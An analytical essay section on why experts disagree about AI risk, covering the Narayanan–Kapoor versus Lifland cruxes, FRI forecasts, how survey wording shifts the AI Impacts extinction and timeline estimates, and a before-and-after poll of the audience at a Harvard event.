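| Can a company build strong AGI in the lab? | More likely than not, within about ten years. | No. It needs long experience in the real world, which limits the pace. |
| What follows when AI automates AI research? | A rapid rise in capabilities. | Probably no superintelligence, because the obstacles lie outside the software. |
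| What do high benchmark scores show? | Some are important evidence of how close AI is to doing AI research. | Little about whether AI can do the job. People will outperform it in many jobs for at least 50 years. |
| Will AI's mundane failures go away? | Probably within ten years. | Much more slowly. |
| Can people control AI without solving alignment? | Only while it is fairly weak. | Other controls will do much of the work. |

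The first two lines matter most. A reader who commented on the article described the difference as one between an internal and an external bottleneck. If limited ability holds AI back, then AI that does research can remove the obstacle by itself. If the need to try things out among real customers, machines and laws holds it back, a cleverer program still has to wait for those trials. This question is narrower than whether AI is "normal", and it can be asked without using that word.

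The definition of strong AGI leaves another difference unresolved. Narayanan and Kapoor regard strong AGI as a property of a system together with its surroundings, whereas the others treat it as something a company could have on its computers before anyone outside knew. So if Narayanan and Kapoor say that strong AGI has not been built, they may mean that nobody has yet put a system to work in enough places, while the others would want to know what the system could do if somebody did. In a few years, this could lead to an argument about words at a time when the answer matters.

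Narayanan and Kapoor don't rule out superintelligence. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a report on a debate between Lifland and Kapoor, they reject the idea that it will arrive in the next few years and see no use in planning for a world beyond that. The joint article says the same of strong AGI that arrives gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor have therefore declined to say whether AI might *eventually* threaten humanity.

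A commenter in the discussion of whether "normal technology" is a misnomer reported that Narayanan had said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. This short-term test is checkable except for the phrase "out of the box". The joint article sets a stricter standard for the same sort of task, comparing AI with a travel agent who might choose an awkward flight to Paris but would never book one to London by accident.

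The signatories said that they were working together on ways to tell, in advance, which future was coming. No list of these seems to have appeared by October 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor were turning their essay into a book for 2027. Lifland discussed the scenario again in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview recorded without his opponents. Asked what sort of claim *AI 2027* makes, he said that its writers had wanted it to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed, and that its timing had been close to Kokotajlo's median when they began. Detail makes any story less likely to come true as written, but he thought it was worth including because specific hypotheses are useful even when each is improbable. This is a fair defence against critics who attack a single event in the story, but it also means that readers can't score the scenario as a forecast and have to score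 the medians instead.

### Numbers and signatures

FRI's participants found no question about the years to 2030 that would close more than about a twentieth of the gap for the median pair, and the writers at the workshop spent two days looking for one without success. Yudkowsky and Christiano also struggled to find one in 2021. These disagreements may be about what happens after some threshold. But people also pick near-term questions they already understand, and well-informed opponents have usually read the same evidence on those.

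FRI's numerical forecasts make it harder to be vague, since a participant who agrees with everybody in words still has to write down 0.1% or 25%. But a median of 11 people can hide large differences among them. The concerned group's first forecasts ran from 4% to 65%, and the sceptics' from 0.0000001% to 3%. With so few participants, the study could not reliably rank most of the cruxes against one another. Nobody has shown that people can forecast events 80 years away, or that they will change their minds in the way they say they will. Concerned participants often said that particular new policies would barely change their forecasts, yet a few of them lowered theirs substantially during the study because policymakers were paying more attention to AI risk.

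The organisers' choice of participants matters just as much. Open Philanthropy had a view on AI risk and helped choose the people who presented that view. The sceptics had already given low forecasts in a tournament, and those who took part were willing to spend 80 hours on an online forum. The result might have been different with sceptics such as Mitchell, who thinks the machines in question are impossible, or LeCun, who thinks he knows how to make them safe.

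The joint article names its signatories, so anyone can ask them what a concession means and hold them to it. Its weakness is the opposite of FRI's. Five people with a deadline can nearly always find a sentence they will all sign, and the list of eleven points doesn't show how hard each one was to write. The article also doesn't address how likely AI is to kill people on a large scale. Readers may conclude that the two sides are close on AI risk, when the article shows only that they are close on audits, benchmarks and the next three years.

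A reader can test any sentence in the joint text by asking what evidence would make one side regret signing it. "Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029" passes, because one signatory's median date had recently been 2028. "AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet" barely passes. The method of elimination would go further if the signatories gave a probability for each point. Lifland already gives a 50% chance of strong AGI by 2035, under a definition that Narayanan and Kapoor helped to write, but they haven't given a figure for the same event.

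## How the wording of survey questions changes the measured disagreement

Giving a probability for each sentence of a joint text would help readers only if everyone who gave one was answering the same question. FRI's forecasters had eight weeks to make sure they were. Most published figures on AI risk come from people who spent a few minutes on someone else's question or made up their own.

*Will AI kill us all?* (2026) lists three of the figures of the second kind that AI researchers gave in 2026. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% and gave no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Hubinger might give a higher figure for a world without regulation,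 and Irving a lower one for the next three years, so nobody can tell from these figures how much the three researchers disagree.

The same person can give different estimates depending on which outcome the question describes. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, reports that in 2023 Christiano put the chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI being built at 20%, and the chance that humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future" by then at 46%. A reader who saw the two numbers in different articles might think they came from two people.

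Estimates of the chance of catastrophe can also depend on how a survey defines the word. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI and gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years under business as usual. The survey counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, for example, and a single bad hurricane can do more than $100 billion of damage.

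In *existential risk from ai survey results*, a forum discussion, one commenter warned that most estimates are not directly comparable, since one covered the period up to 2070 and another the next hundred years. The commenter compared them anyway, but advised readers to be very skeptical of the result.

### The same outcome in several wordings

A survey can measure how much the wording matters by giving different wordings to random groups. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) did this in autumn 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. Each person received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Nearly all of them also answered a more general question, which required them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more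 cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among possible long-run results, from extremely good to extremely bad.

| What the question asked about | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| The same, caused by human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| The same, caused by future AI advances within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
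| "Extremely bad" long-run results "(e.g. human extinction)", given such machines | 2,704 | 9% | 5% |

The second row should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. A consistent person can't think one way is likelier than all the ways together. The gap between the two means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 2022 survey, with about 150 people in each group, also had medians of 5% and 10%.

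People often find an outcome more believable once they hear a cause for it, although the extra detail can't make it more likely. Or some respondents may have read the second question as asking how likely extinction would be *if* people lost control, which is a different question with a higher answer. The survey data can't show whether the wording influenced people who understood the question or changed what they thought they were answering.

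The answer in the fourth row, by contrast, is lower than expected. "Extremely bad" covers more than extinction, and the question assumed that the machines exist, both of which should have raised the answer. But the mean was 9%, little more than half the mean in the first row, and the same people had answered both kinds of question. They probably gave the worst outcome a lower probability because they also had to assign probability to the good ones.

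Grace and colleagues call the answers mostly consistent, since the medians are all 5% or 10%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* makes the same point in response to criticisms of the survey's methods. That is a fair reply to the objection that the result depends on one loaded phrase, but it does not answer the complaint in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking people about extinction in this way pushes them towards alarm. All four wordings mention extinction, so a bias they share would not show up as a difference between them.

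Grace and colleagues describe a much larger effect from another study, in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Those who first saw example odds of other rare events gave estimates lower by a factor of nearly a million, roughly the difference between one in 20 and one in 20 million. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers are less open to this effect, partly because researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers. But that is weak evidence, since people who are already worried will have thought about it more.

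Rewording a question that already mentions extinction therefore seems to change the median by a factor of about two and the mean by five to ten percentage points. That could explain why two headlines differ, but not the gap of more than 150-fold between FRI's two groups, who shared one definition anyway. Changing what people compare the risk with could shift their estimates far more, but AI Impacts did not vary this in any of the wordings it tried.

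### All tasks or all occupations

The wording had a larger effect on dates. One group of researchers, asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, gave a combined forecast of a 50% chance by 2047. Another group, asked the same question about every *occupation*, gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is made of tasks, so the second date should be little or no later than the first.

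Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ by about 70 years, but they offer several guesses. Respondents may have thought only of physical work when they read "occupations". They may have pictured employers actually replacing people, although the question was only about whether this would be feasible. The question about tasks also included the assumption that science continues without major disruption, and the question about occupations did not. Each guess describes a way in which two people could use "human-level AI" to mean different events. Someone who cites 2047 and someone who cites 2116 could disagree about how close such AI is while quoting the same survey.

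Forecasts also vary with whether the question asks for a date or a probability. Some respondents named the year by which they would give machines a 50% chance of doing every task, and others gave a probability for each of several fixed years. The 50% date was 17 years away by the first method and 34 years away by the second. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) counts framing effects like these among the known weaknesses of expert surveys.

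### The results published in 2026

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* ("Not only the tech companies' rebels are afraid", 2026), the median answer to the general extinction question doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The combined forecast for machines that can do every task moved to 2042, and the one for every occupation moved to 2098, so the two were still 56 years apart.

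The doubling of the median exaggerates how much the answers differed. People answer such questions in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them say 10% or more. In 2023, between 41% and 51% did so, depending on which of the three extinction questions they received. In 2024, 51% did so across the three questions together. A modest change in opinion, or a switch to the question about control, is enough to double the median.

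The mean for the three wordings together was 18.2%, almost identical to the mean for the general wording. A pooled mean can hide differences between wordings, so this similarity doesn't show that the wording had stopped mattering. In 2023, the pooled mean was 16.6%, close to the 16.2% for the general wording, although the means for the other two wordings were five points apart.

The range of answers is more informative. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania points out that a quarter of the researchers in the December 2024 survey put the chance at 1% or less and a quarter put it at 25% or more. The middle half of the answers covers a 25-fold range, more than ten times the difference rewording made to the median in 2023. Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

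About 10% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied, compared with 15% the year before. In the peer-reviewed report of the 2023 survey, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups had responded at similar rates, which makes a badly skewed sample less likely. But they could compare only known characteristics, and nobody knows what those who didn't reply think about extinction. Portfolio adds that the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list.

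### Agreeing about the danger and reporting different risks

People who read the same words can still make different assumptions about what happens before the catastrophe. Two readers commenting on Hanania's post suggested that some of the low forecasts may come from people who expect governments to restrict AI in time. If so, those forecasts assume regulation and don't support arguments against it.

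An invented example shows how much it can matter whether a survey asks about the risk without safety work or the overall risk. Ana and Ben both see a 40% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe if nobody did safety work. In this example, successful safety work removes the risk entirely and failed work leaves it unchanged. Ana expects the work to succeed 95% of the time, so her overall risk is 0.40 × 0.05, or 2%. Ben expects it to succeed half the time, so his is 0.40 × 0.50, or 20%.

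| | Risk without safety work | Chance that the work succeeds | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 95% | 2% |
| Ben | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Carla | 80% | 87.5% | 10% |
| Dev | 12.5% | 20% | 10% |

On a questionnaire that asks only for the overall risk, Ana looks like a sceptic and Ben looks worried, though they agree about how dangerous the technology is. They disagree substantively about engineers and institutions. Carla and Dev appear to agree but share hardly any beliefs. Carla thinks safety work lowers the risk by 70 points, while Dev thinks it lowers the risk by 2.5 points and might reasonably ask whether the work is worth the money.

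Ana and Ben would both oppose a plan to abolish safety work. Ana would oppose it more strongly, because she thinks it would raise the risk by 38 points, while Ben thinks it would raise it by only 20. Someone who gives a low overall estimate may therefore still think precautions are necessary.

Suppose Ana and someone who shares all her beliefs are asked for "the risk from AI." Ana allows for the safety work she expects and says 2%, while the other person takes the phrase to mean the risk if nobody acts and says 40%. Their answers differ by a factor of 20, but the dispute is purely verbal. The same confusion arose at the Munk debate, where the debaters gave too few numbers to show how much of the gap between them came from it. A questionnaire could prevent it by asking separately for the risk without safety work and the chance that the work succeeds.

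### The Harvard audience

One recent survey, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), did fix a condition. It compares people's answers to identical questions before and after an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares, who by then was MIRI's president, summarised the case made in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues, such as that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

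Kestin and Soares took AI Impacts' general wording about extinction or severe disempowerment and added an instruction to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Respondents chose one of seven ranges. Of about 180 people present, 129 answered beforehand and 113 afterwards, and Kestin and Soares could match 89 who answered both times.

Before the event, the median answer was the 40–60% range. Afterwards it was 60–80%. Kestin and Soares report this as a rise from 50% to 70%, using the middle of each range, but the median could only stay put or move by a whole range. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved up, six moved down and 54 did not change their answer. The shifts depended on how much people had already heard about the subject:

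| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The "unimpeded" clause rules out Ana's low estimate if she was counting on governments to force companies to be careful, but not if she was counting on the companies' own engineers, as LeCun does. So the clause removes some of the ambiguity in a bare "is AI a threat?" A version that also included the assumption of no safety work at all would have come closer to Ana and Ben's shared 40%, though few people would find that assumption realistic.

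In 2023, AI researchers gave a median of 5% for the same outcome when asked without the clause. Kestin and Soares suggest five reasons for the tenfold difference: who chose to attend, who the two groups were, the added clause, the seven ranges and more than two years of progress in AI. Everyone in the room answered with the clause, so how much of the difference it explains is unknown.

The ranges may have mattered a good deal. The 40–60% option was the middle one of the seven, and people who are unsure often choose the middle. Someone who thought the risk was one in a million had to share the lowest option with someone who thought it was 4%. Each range also had a verbal label, which for 5–20% was "unlikely". SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on interviews with laboratory staff, quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind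 as putting the chance of extinction at at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high. A respondent who chose by the label might not have noticed that an unlikely event can still be far too likely to accept.

Before and after the event, participants also said whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%. Since 43% had put the risk below 40% before the event, at least a third of the matched participants gave an estimate that low and still agreed. In 2023, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement, and in 2024 about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did.

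### Persuasion or clarification

The questions were identical, so a change in wording can't explain the shifts, but people may have come to interpret the words differently. For example, a newcomer could learn from an hour of discussion that the question is about machines far more capable than a chatbot, and might then raise their estimate without changing any belief about the future.

The pattern of answers suggests that the event changed people's estimates more by persuading them than by clarifying the question. If newcomers had misread the question at first, their answers should have started far from those of people who knew the subject and ended closer. But Kestin and Soares found that familiarity made no significant difference to the answers beforehand, and that afterwards, the less people had known, the higher their estimates tended to be. The event seems to have moved newcomers' answers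 away from those of the people best placed to understand the question. Newcomers also gained the most confidence, as one would expect of people who had heard a good speaker, whether or not he was right.

This evidence is thin. Everyone present had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with an alarming title, and only half of them are in the matched sample. The expert group had ten members, and two of them account for its whole shift. Some people may have felt they ought to report more worry after the talk, though the poll was anonymous. The speaker and the moderator wrote the paper, but they list nearly all of these weaknesses themselves. The organisers of another event could test for clarification directly by giving half the audience the question without the clause and asking everyone, before and after, what they had assumed about governments and safety work.
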